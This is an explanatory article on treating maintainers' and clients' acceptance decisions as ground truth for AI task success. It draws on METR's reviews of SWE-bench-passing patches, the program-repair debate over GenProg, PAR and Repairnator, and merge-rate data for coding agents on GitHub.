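# Using real-world acceptance decisions as ground truth for AI task success

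## What it means to count acceptance as success

Researchers often judge whether an AI system has succeeded at a task with an automated check, a program (usually a set of tests) that scores the work without a person. They can instead look at whether a gatekeeper accepts the work. A gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether to take it, such as the developer who looks after a software project, the editor or reviewer of a journal, or the client who ordered a video. The gatekeeper's yes or no on a finished piece of work is an acceptance decision. Using acceptance decisions as ground truth means treating them as the right answer, which tests and other easier measures ought to match.

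Tests and gatekeepers can disagree about the same piece of work, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a small example. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, set Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work on 18 programming jobs from two open-source projects. The model ran as an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the resulting changes. Four had passed every test that the projects' developers had written for the job, but the reviewers thought none of the four was fit to go into the project as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. The one nearest to finished also had at least two other faults, from a list that covered documentation, formatting, brittle or unreadable code, and core logic, and it needed an estimated 15 minutes of repair by a person. METR calls its repair estimates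 very rough, and the developers who knew the projects best did not make them.

### How tests score a code change

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, where anyone can report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue. People propose changes to the code by sending pull requests, which a maintainer (a person with authority over the repository) can merge into the code or close. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that maintainers merge. It depends a good deal on which requests are counted, because including open requests and drafts not yet offered for review lowers it.

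The agent could not see METR's tests while it worked, so it could not write code to fit them. One job asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji of a whole family counts as one. The human developer had written 26 tests for it. One test runs the function on the word "hello" with the positions −5 and −2, and passes only if the result is "hel". The agent's version contains a line for texts of zero characters, but the line can never take effect because the code has just added one to the count. Tests of the output cannot catch this, but a person reading the code can, and may want the line removed.

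SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, works the same way on a larger scale. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged by maintainers, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

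For each task, an AI system gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the human fix, and has to write a patch, a file of edits to the code. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. This fix, which maintainers originally merged, is called the golden patch. The program also runs tests that passed both before and after the golden patch, a median of 51 per task. If the AI system's patch applies and every test passes, the issue counts as resolved. The score is a pass rate, the percentage of issues resolved.

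SWE-bench relies on maintainers' judgement only for the golden patch and its tests, which they merged. They do not review the AI system's patch. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how three annotators screened each task for a clear description and fair tests, producing the 500-task subset SWE-bench Verified. It notes that a patch can still pass these tests while introducing bugs they do not cover. Tests can also be too strict and reject valid solutions, because a developer writes the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. Passing unacceptable patches seems to be the larger problem, since maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed. Even so, OpenAI's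 *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives tests that reject correct solutions as one of its two reasons for dropping the Verified set, along with contamination, since models have seen the tasks in training.

### Acceptance as part of success and as evidence of it

A person's acceptance of work can be part of what makes it successful, or it can be evidence that the work succeeded. If a restaurant owner pays for a thirty-second advertisement, watches it and is happy with it, her approval is part of the success, because the job was to give her an advertisement she wanted. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance commissions, borrows this standard. If a maintainer merges a change because he believes it makes the program faster, his belief has no effect on the program's speed. His merge is evidence that the program is faster, and it is about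 as reliable as whatever he did to check.

Acceptance is sometimes weak evidence that a change does what its author claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the coding agent Devin submitted a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and claimed that it cut a slow function's running time from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a tighter time limit in the accompanying test, a second approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement.

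Most real acceptance decisions combine factual judgments, which can be wrong, with judgments that are largely up to the person deciding. A maintainer who merges a function because it seems faster may be wrong about its speed. He is also agreeing to maintain it, possibly for years, and he is more or less by definition right about whether the code is clear enough for him to want to do that.

This distinction affects what counts as an error. Where acceptance is evidence of success, a mistaken acceptance is a measurement error. Someone can time the program, count how often maintainers get it wrong, and correct the score. The advertisement has no such independent check. The owner may change her mind next month or find out that the music was stolen, but she was still satisfied at the time. The record of her decision can be wrong, though, if she clicked "approve" in a hurry or somebody else guessed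 on her behalf.

### Errors, validity and reliability

Reviewers can accept bad work (a false acceptance) or reject good work (a false rejection). Qi and colleagues counted both by running 53 speed fixes written by coding agents, 30 that maintainers had merged and 23 that they had rejected, and comparing each result with what the pull request had claimed.

| Decision | Claimed speed-up held | Claimed speed-up did not hold | Total |
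|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 18 | 12 (false acceptances) | 30 |
| Rejected | 6 (false rejections) | 17 | 23 |

If success means only achieving the claimed speedup, 40% of the merged fixes were false acceptances and 26% of the rejected ones were false rejections. Both figures depend on that definition. Three of the 12 falsely accepted fixes did make the program faster, but by less than the agent had claimed, so counting any real gain as success would leave nine false acceptances. Maintainers may also have had sound reasons unrelated to speed for rejecting some of the six fast fixes. Neither group of fixes is a random sample, since the rejected fixes all came with a measurement and the merged ones all changed a test. The check on the rejected fixes was also only a pilot of three runs, mostly on workloads that an agent had built. These counts therefore don't show what share of all good fixes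 maintainers reject.

Counting acceptances bears on validity, which is whether a measure captures what one wants to know. Reliability is whether the measure gives the same result when repeated. A test suite is reliable because it will usually give the same result when run twice on the same code, but a pass may not mean that the software is fit to use.

Human acceptance decisions are noisy. METR asked maintainers to review 47 golden patches that their projects had merged long before, without telling them who wrote the code. The maintainers accepted about 68%. Standards may have changed since the merges, and the reviewers did not have the automated tests they normally see. Still, if reviewers reject about a third of the work their own projects once accepted, then some rejections of an AI system's work are also noise, and its raw acceptance rate understates the quality of that work.

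### What a measure misses and what it picks up

A measure is less valid when it leaves out part of what matters. Tests of a program's output leave out most of what METR's reviewers complained about. Of the four changes that passed the tests, three had missing or substandard documentation and three had formatting or typing problems. Acceptance also misses problems. Qi and colleagues ran 30 speed fixes that maintainers had merged, and 14 of them changed what the program does on inputs that no test covered.

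A measure can also reflect things that do not matter. An overly strict test rewards similarity to the golden patch, and acceptance depends partly on who submitted the work. Qi and colleagues cite two earlier findings on this. In 2014, Tsay and colleagues found across 659,501 pull requests that a submitter's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. In 2021, Wyrich and colleagues found that maintainers merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people. Bots may send worse work, so this gap does not by itself show prejudice.

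Whether the sender matters depends on what one is trying to measure. In February 2026 an AI agent sent a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The request replaced one way of stacking arrays with another that ran 24% to 36% faster, according to the benchmark figures in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the request. The project closed it. Matplotlib reserves some issues for new contributors, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, replied that running speed is one consideration among many, along with the burden on reviewers and the health of the community. The refusal is noise in a measure of whether the agent can speed up code, but it was a good decision for matplotlib, which wants beginners to have somewhere to start.

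### Live decisions, hypothetical ones and rubrics

Live acceptance is a decision that a gatekeeper makes in the ordinary course of work, with real consequences. If a maintainer merges bad code, it becomes part of the project. In hypothetical acceptance, a judge says for a study what he or she would accept, as the four maintainers did in METR's 2026 study. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. It asked them to review as they would in real life, but on private copies of the repositories, so nothing they approved would go into the real projects.

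METR's setup is somewhat less realistic than live acceptance records, but it gave METR more control. METR could hide whether a person or a model had written a patch, and could get a decision on every patch it cared about. Live records are less complete because maintainers decide only on what people choose to send them and sometimes never answer.

A rubric replaces the gatekeeper with a written list of criteria against which somebody scores the work. In METR's 2025 review, staff scored each change 0 or 1 on five kinds of fault and counted it as complete only if it had none. An LLM judge, a language model that scores work in place of a person, can apply the same list. The result is only as good as the match between the list and what the real gatekeeper would decide, and METR warns that a change free of all five faults might still have others.

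### The dispute over automatic program repair

Researchers in automatic program repair argued about what counts as success years before coding agents existed. The field's best-known system, GenProg, made random edits to a faulty program until some version passed all the tests.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches*, complained that GenProg could produce nonsensical patches. In one example, Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, crashed when it looked up an entry at a position that did not exist in a list. GenProg's patch replaced the lookup with a default value and passed every test. Kim and colleagues built PAR, which uses ten templates drawn from fixes that people write, such as checking a position before using it. Judged by the tests, PAR fixed 27 of 119 bugs and GenProg fixed 16.

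Because all of these patches passed the tests, Kim and colleagues could not use tests to rank them. Instead, they asked 17 students and 68 developers to act as reviewers and rank the patches for the five bugs that both systems had fixed. The developers gave PAR's patches an average rank of 1.82 (1 is best), about the same as human patches at 1.81 and better than GenProg's at 2.36. On the Rhino crash, though, the students ranked the supposedly nonsensical patch last, while the developers preferred it (2.00) to PAR's (2.40).

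Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, objected that none of the judges worked on the programs being patched. Without knowing the code, he argued, they could say little more than whether a patch looked good. He also doubted that the question of which patch is better always has an answer. He made up two fixes for one bug, one that acts only when a number equals 2 and one that acts when it is 2 or less. Both pass every test, and his own research group could not agree on which was better. Acceptability also depends on how the patch will be used. A patch has to be readable if people will maintain it, but not if it only keeps a running system from crashing for the moment. He proposed working out what makes a test suite good enough to trust.

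*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg's published patches and showed how far the existing test suites were from that standard. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Of the 414 patches behind that figure, only 110 gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program had ended without an error code, so a patched program could write a wrong image and pass. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself a PHP program and ran on the patched version, so a patch bad enough to crash the script could count as a success. These checks may well have been reliable, but they were not valid tests of whether a patch fixed the defect.

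Most of the 110 patches were wrong too. All but six amounted to deleting part of the program or making it stop early, and the patches for one libtiff defect brought back an old security hole. GenProg produced correct patches for two of the 105 defects. After the MIT team repaired the scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced no patches. This supports Monperrus's view that better tests are valuable, at least for keeping bad patches out.

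Human judges had not clearly done better. An earlier study had found GenProg's patches as easy to maintain as human-written ones, but Qi and colleagues found no sign in it that any of the developers had noticed the patches were wrong. They also asked repeatedly for PAR's patches but never got them, so they could not inspect the ones that Kim's reviewers had liked.

Monperrus and colleagues then ran Repairnator, a bot that watched public projects for failing tests and tried to write a fix within minutes. A patch counted as a success if it came before a human fix and a developer merged it. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) reports five such patches. A developer merged the first patch 35 minutes after the team had approved it for sending, remarking that he thought he had already fixed this. The developers knew their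 own code and had to maintain it after merging a patch, which answers much of the 2014 objection. However, they did not know they were judging a bot's work. The team sent the patches under the name of Luc Esape, an invented junior engineer with a profile picture, because earlier research had found that developers accept the same contribution less readily from a machine. The team disclosed afterwards that Luc Esape was a bot.

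Repairnator's success rate depends on whether its five merged patches are divided by the number of patches proposed, patches drafted or failures processed. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports 6,173 failures processed and 102 patches drafted. A team member checked patches for artificial or convoluted code before any went out, and the team proposed 12. The five merges are 42% of the patches proposed, including those that got no reply, 5% of those drafted, and less than 0.1% of the failures processed. Among the seven patches that developers did not merge, some received no reply, and others drew requests for further changes, which Repairnator could not make.

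## Maintainers judge patches that passed SWE-bench

Repairnator's five merged patches are too few to show how often maintainers and tests disagree. METR has tried twice to measure this. In August 2025 its staff reviewed a small batch of changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in March 2026 it published a larger study in which working maintainers reviewed patches from five models.

### The 2025 pilot

The pilot's 18 tasks came from an earlier METR experiment, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. Fifteen tasks were from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three were from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each task had taken a person between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points.

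None of the 15 changes that METR's staff then reviewed was fit to merge as it stood. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault on METR's list, and three changes had all five. The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a change up to standard, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. That 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task.

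Apart from broken core logic, the faults were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed. Formatting or typing problems appeared in 75% of the passing changes and 73% of the failing ones, and documentation problems in 75% and 89%. With only four passing changes, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that the tests measured whether the core logic worked and gave little information about other faults.

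The reviewers in the pilot were METR staff who did not maintain either project. They did not review any human-written changes in the same way, so the pilot cannot show how many of those they would also have failed. The work was also demanding. Both projects are large and have high standards for documentation and tests, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

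### How the 2026 study worked

Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush ran the second study for METR. They recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing framework pytest. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

The patches came from runs that the research organisation Epoch AI had already made with five models. For the main analysis, METR sent maintainers only the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and counted every failing patch as rejected without review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 passing patches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 51, Claude Opus 4 60, GPT-5 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63. Maintainers reviewed these 265 patches and, separately, 31 failing ones, which gives the total of 296 AI patches that METR reports.

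METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches, and its private copies showed each repository as it was when the issue was open. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason when they requested changes. They also estimated how much progress each patch had made toward one they could merge, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

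METR asked the maintainers to review as they would in real life, with two exceptions. Maintainers normally see the results of continuous integration, a system that runs tests and style checks on every pull request. It would not run on the old copies, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. This probably helped the AI patches a good deal, since inadequate tests had counted against every passing change in the pilot.

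A maintainer might see the same issue several times with different patches, and could have grown stricter or more lenient over time. METR sent the patches out in waves, with no issue appearing twice in one wave, and checked whether the acceptance rate changed across waves. The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, but the standard error was 3.7, so there is no sign that the order mattered.

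The maintainers reviewed 47 golden patches, a random half of the human solutions, in the same way and accepted about 68% of them.

### The size of the gap

On average, the share of patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR's headline figure is smaller, 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), because METR first divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by 68%, their acceptance rate for golden patches, so a model that matches that rate scores 100%.

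The two gaps together imply the averages behind them. If P is the average pass rate and M is the average share accepted, then P − M = 34.9 and P − M/0.68 = 24.2. Solving for both gives these approximate figures:

| Average over the five models | Share of all patches |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% |
| Accepted, after dividing by 68% | 33% |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed, which is 58% of the rate for golden patches. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after adjusting for the golden-patch rate. Based on the averages, the rejected share is closer to 40% with the adjustment and 60% without it.

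Some of these rejected patches were nearly mergeable, so METR also tried a looser standard. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of golden patches met. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points, down from 34.9, so maintainers thought many of the passing patches needed substantial work.

### Correcting for noisy reviewers

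METR's division by 68% is a special case of a general correction. Suppose that a share p of all patches is good, that reviewers accept good patches at a rate s, and that they accept bad ones at a rate f. The share they accept altogether, A, is then

A = ps + (1 − p)f

and solving for p gives

p = (A − f)/(s − f).

METR sets s, the share of good patches that maintainers accept, to 68%, based on the golden patches. It in effect sets f, the share of bad patches they accept, to zero. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the formula then gives 34/68, or 50%. If f is actually 10%, the formula gives (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, so setting f to zero would overstate the model's score by nine points.

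The value of s is uncertain too, because it rests on about 32 acceptances out of 47. A standard 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out, as it acknowledges. For a model with 34% of its patches accepted, the estimated share of good patches moves as follows:

| Acceptance rate of good patches (s) | No bad patches accepted (f = 0) | One in ten accepted (f = 10%) |
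|---|---|---|
| 54% | 63% | 55% |
| 68% | 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 43% | 34% |

The same range of s would put METR's average gap between about 15 and 29 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat wider because the 47 decisions came from only four people, each with their own habits. The gap still remains, since closing it would require a true acceptance rate for golden patches below about 40%.

Nobody measured f in METR's study. It is unlikely to be zero, because the maintainers could not run tests or style checks and may have missed bugs when only reading the code, so setting it to zero favors the models. The tests had already screened out about 42% of the patches, which left maintainers fewer bad ones to let through than in the simple example. If the formula is applied only to the patches they reviewed, an f of 10% lowers the share of good patches from 58% to about 51% and widens the average gap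 from 24 points to 28 or 29.

Whether the 68% estimate of s is too high or too low is less clear. METR treats every refusal of a golden patch as noise. If all the refusals were instead justified because standards had risen, reviewers would have made no mistakes about good work, s would be 100%, and the unadjusted gap of 34.9 points would be correct. But the golden patches are in the projects' code today, and a maintainer may have recognised some of them, which would make 68% too high and the adjustment too small.

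### Patches that failed the tests

METR counts every failing patch as rejected, which assumes that SWE-bench's tests never fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. The 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, allow a small check of this assumption. The tests had failed a valid patch on one of those issues, a rate of 3.7%. METR corrected its results for this rate and found little change.

The sample only weakly supports the assumption. METR took the 31 patches from a trial run and a later check rather than drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

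Only a large error would change the gap much, though. If the error were 3.7%, maintainers would have accepted about 1.6% more of all patches, and the adjusted gap would be about 22 points. If it were 19%, they would have accepted 8% more, and the gap would fall to about 12 points.

### Why maintainers asked for changes

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. The most serious reason was that the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs of its own, and the next was that it broke other code. The mildest was poor code quality, which covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions. METR put rejections without a recorded reason in a separate category.

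The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. The share of patches they accepted barely rose with Opus 4, but on many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, they now objected only to code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

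Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, thinks the quality complaints partly reflect personal taste. Good style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion", he says in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). Another maintainer might indeed have accepted some of these patches. But the same four maintainers also judged the golden patches, so the adjustment already accounts for their general strictness. It doesn't account for a dislike of habits peculiar to AI-written code, and METR concedes that such habits could have revealed whether a patch was written by AI.

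A maintainer's taste also deserves some weight, since the maintainer has to keep working with the code. Whether a patch fixes the bug is a factual question, though, and a better test could in principle have caught one that didn't.

### One attempt, without feedback

When a maintainer requests changes on a real pull request, the author usually revises it, and the two go back and forth. Most of the golden patches came out of this process, whereas METR's agents had one attempt and never saw the reviews. METR therefore warns against treating the golden patches' 68% and the AI models' rates as a fair comparison between humans and AI.

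No one had tried hard to get mergeable work out of the models, either. METR used existing benchmark runs from Epoch AI, which all had the same tools and prompts and whose scores tend to be lower than those the model makers report. In the pilot, METR had spent a few hours on the agent's instructions, mainly those about testing and submitting the work. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. An agent that has never been told about a project's conventions will break some of them, as a new human contributor would.

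Someone who reads a benchmark score of 60% as "this agent can close 60% of issues without help" will be badly wrong. METR's figures are less informative for someone who plans to review each patch and send it back with comments, because METR did not measure how many rounds of comments a patch would need. Live merge rates include patches revised after such comments. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers merged 57% of 1,105 closed speed fixes by agents, though that is a different kind of work and not all of it had an independent reviewer.

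### Differences between the three projects

In all three projects, maintainers accepted fewer patches than passed the tests, but the gap varied widely. The issue counts in this table come from the software developer Simon Willison, and the other figures come from METR. The last column shows how much faster the pass rate rose than the acceptance rate, so a negative number means acceptance rose faster.

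| Project | Issues | Maintainers | Adjusted gap, in points (standard error) | Difference in yearly gain, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 32 | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 44 | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 19 | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn. Pytest may have higher standards, its issues may be of a kind that models solve clumsily, or its one reviewer may be strict. Having only one reviewer makes it impossible to separate these explanations. METR split the scikit-learn patches between maintainers rather than having two people judge the same patch, so how much maintainers of the same project agree with each other remains unknown.

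METR shows that the five models pass the tests about as often on these 95 issues as on all 500. This suggests that the sample is about as difficult as the full benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers are typical. By Willison's count, 231 of the 500 issues come from Django, a framework for building websites, and no Django maintainer took part. The gap for the whole benchmark would be much larger than 24 points if Django's maintainers are as strict as the one from pytest, and smaller if they are lenient.

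### From pass rates to time horizons

METR also expressed the gap in terms of a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. To calculate it, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success on SWE-bench issues to the estimated time a person would need for each. The method comes from Kwa et al. (2025) and has become a common way to describe AI progress. METR fitted each model's curve twice, once to the test results and once to the maintainers' decisions.

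| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates the overstatement for Sonnet 4.5 at roughly sevenfold. A moderate difference in success rates becomes a large difference in time when success falls slowly as tasks get longer, because task length must then change a lot for the success rate to reach 50%.

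The exact minutes are not very reliable. SWE-bench's annotators sorted the issues into broad time ranges, and METR replaced each range with a single value, so an issue rated at 15 minutes to an hour counts as 30 minutes. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of whether benchmark tasks appeared in models' training data, gives the breakdown for all 500 issues: 194 under 15 minutes, 261 from 15 minutes to an hour, 42 from one to four hours, and three over four hours. The two lowest ranges therefore hold 91% of the issues. A horizon of two or four minutes falls within the lowest range, where two-minute and ten-minute jobs are given the same value.

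Reviewer noise may also account for part of the drop. METR does not mention dividing by 68% when it describes these curves. If it used the maintainers' raw decisions, a model had to do about three-quarters as well as the golden patches to reach 50%, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of golden patches. METR relies only on the broad finding that tests give a much longer horizon than maintainers do.

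### Whether merge rates were improving

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' scores by release date and found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the evidence for a slower trend weak. The comparison of time horizons is too imprecise to strengthen it, because the confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

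Even a real difference of 9.6 points a year would not show that models had stopped getting better at what maintainers want. The number of passing patches rose from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Sonnet 4.5, out of about 95 each, which is roughly 28 percentage points a year on a straight line. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, after adjustment, the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate would still have widened by about 12 points a year, close to the observed 9.6, because there were more passing patches to reject. The adjusted acceptance rate also rose by about 18 points a year, although much of that slope comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low starting score.

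The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* looked at the same acceptance rates and found no steady rise. It suggests that the rates may have stepped up towards the end of 2024 but have not improved since early 2025. To test this, the post left out each of the five models in turn, fitted a curve to the other four, and measured the error in predicting the one left out. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and its square root gives a typical error in percentage points.

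| Shape fitted to the acceptance rates | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

Both trend lines that stay flat after early 2025 predicted better than the sloped one, and the post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year.

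Five data points are far too few to support that conclusion. The typical errors of the shapes compared differ by little more than a point. The line that scores best is flat throughout, which would mean no progress even since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and so no step in late 2024 either. With so few data points, a test of this kind favours the simplest shape almost regardless of the true trend.

By a rough calculation, the test could easily miss a real rise of ten percentage points in acceptance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, eight months before the next model in the set. When the test leaves it out, the sloping line has to be extended far back from four closely spaced points, which magnifies small errors in them. Given the five release dates, the sloping line beats the flat one on average only if acceptance rose over the whole period by more than about 2.4 times the random error in one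 model's rate. For a model with 23% of its patches accepted, that error is at least 4 percentage points before adjustment.

The trend also depends on which models were tested. Four of the five came from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and they differed in size and price. GPT-5 did poorly with the maintainers and came near the end of the period, so it pulls the later part of the line down. Without it, the time horizons based on maintainers' decisions are 6, 4 and 8 minutes for the models from early 2025 on, which could be a rise or noise.

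Recording only whether each patch was accepted also hides some kinds of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to having only style faults. This barely changed the acceptance rate, because a patch with one remaining fault counts the same as a patch with five, although someone finishing the work by hand would notice the difference. The blogger was still right on the narrower point that METR's data contain no clear evidence of a rise in acceptance during 2025.

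### Models since Sonnet 4.5

The post acknowledges reports of another jump in ability after Sonnet 4.5, but says nobody had measured merge rates for the newer models as carefully. That is still true of METR's design. METR's *Notes* (through 16 November 2026) and *Updates* (through 5 November) include no repeat of the maintainer study, although METR has evaluated much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, for other purposes. FrontierCode, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether newer models write mergeable code, but it scores them against rubrics.

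At least one related METR finding from early 2025 is now dated. METR's developer experiment found that AI tools slowed developers down, which METR suggested was slightly less surprising given the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI tools were likely speeding developers up more than they had a year earlier. It could not say by how much, partly because a growing number of developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI.

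Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he gets now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) reports that within about a year, AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". He bases this on real decisions about what to merge and seven years of knowledge of the code. But he does not say how many pull requests he merged, and he cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from contributors learning to use them better.

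## Merge rates of agent pull requests on GitHub

De Icaza's impressions come from one project, but merge counts for thousands of projects are easy to get because GitHub shows what happened to every pull request in a public repository. These counts record live acceptance on a far larger scale than METR's study with four maintainers, but they often don't show who reviewed the code or why a request wasn't merged.

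### What AIDev records

Most of the counts come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. The requests were made to 116,211 repositories, and the collection stops at 1 August 2025. Each entry includes the request's agent, description, dates and state (merged, closed without a merge, or still open).

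Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). Li and colleagues also collected the comments, reviews, commits (saved sets of edits) and linked issues for this subset. Its requests run from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Agents have changed a great deal since then, so the data are more useful for learning how merge rates vary than for judging today's agents.

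*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) says the dataset identifies an agent's work by the agent's bot account, labels its platform adds, or information stored with the commits. If a developer pastes in an agent's code without leaving any of these traces, the pull request does not count as an agent's. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the dataset also lacks projects that ban AI contributions.

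### The headline rates

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24,014 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 71.5%, were merged. This rate and those in the table are shares of all requests, including open ones and drafts.

| Agent | Requests | Merge rate (all requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
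| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Codex accounts for 65% of the pull requests, so its merge rate largely determines the overall rate. The other four agents have a combined merge rate of 51%.

Codex's share of pull requests depends on which repositories are included. The first release of the dataset, which the same team described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), held 456,535 requests, 90% of them from Codex. Among repositories with at least 500 stars, Codex's share was only 38%. Weighting the merge rates in the table by each agent's share in those repositories would lower the overall rate from 71.5% to about 63%.

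Merge rates also vary by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found the highest rates for documentation (84%) and changes to continuous integration (79%), and the lowest for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%), again counting all requests. The mix of agents distorts some of these comparisons too. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives rates for each agent and task type, and four of the five agents had a higher merge rate for changes to the build configuration than for tests. Pooling the agents reverses the order, to about 79% for tests against 75% for build changes, because Codex wrote 86% of the test requests but only 63% of the build requests.

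An agent's merge rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people's own pull requests get merged. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Claude Code in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They searched repositories with at least ten stars for pull requests from late February to April 2025 that contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". They matched 567 of these, from 157 projects, with 567 that the same developers had made to the same projects without the agent. Excluding requests that were still open, 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the human ones were merged.

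Of the merged Claude Code requests, 54.9% had a single commit, so nobody revised them after submission. The figure for human requests was 58.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers could still have corrected the agent's code before opening these single-commit requests. Of the 214 Claude Code requests revised after submission, 102 received bug fixes, so about a fifth of all merged Claude Code requests had bugs fixed between submission and merge.

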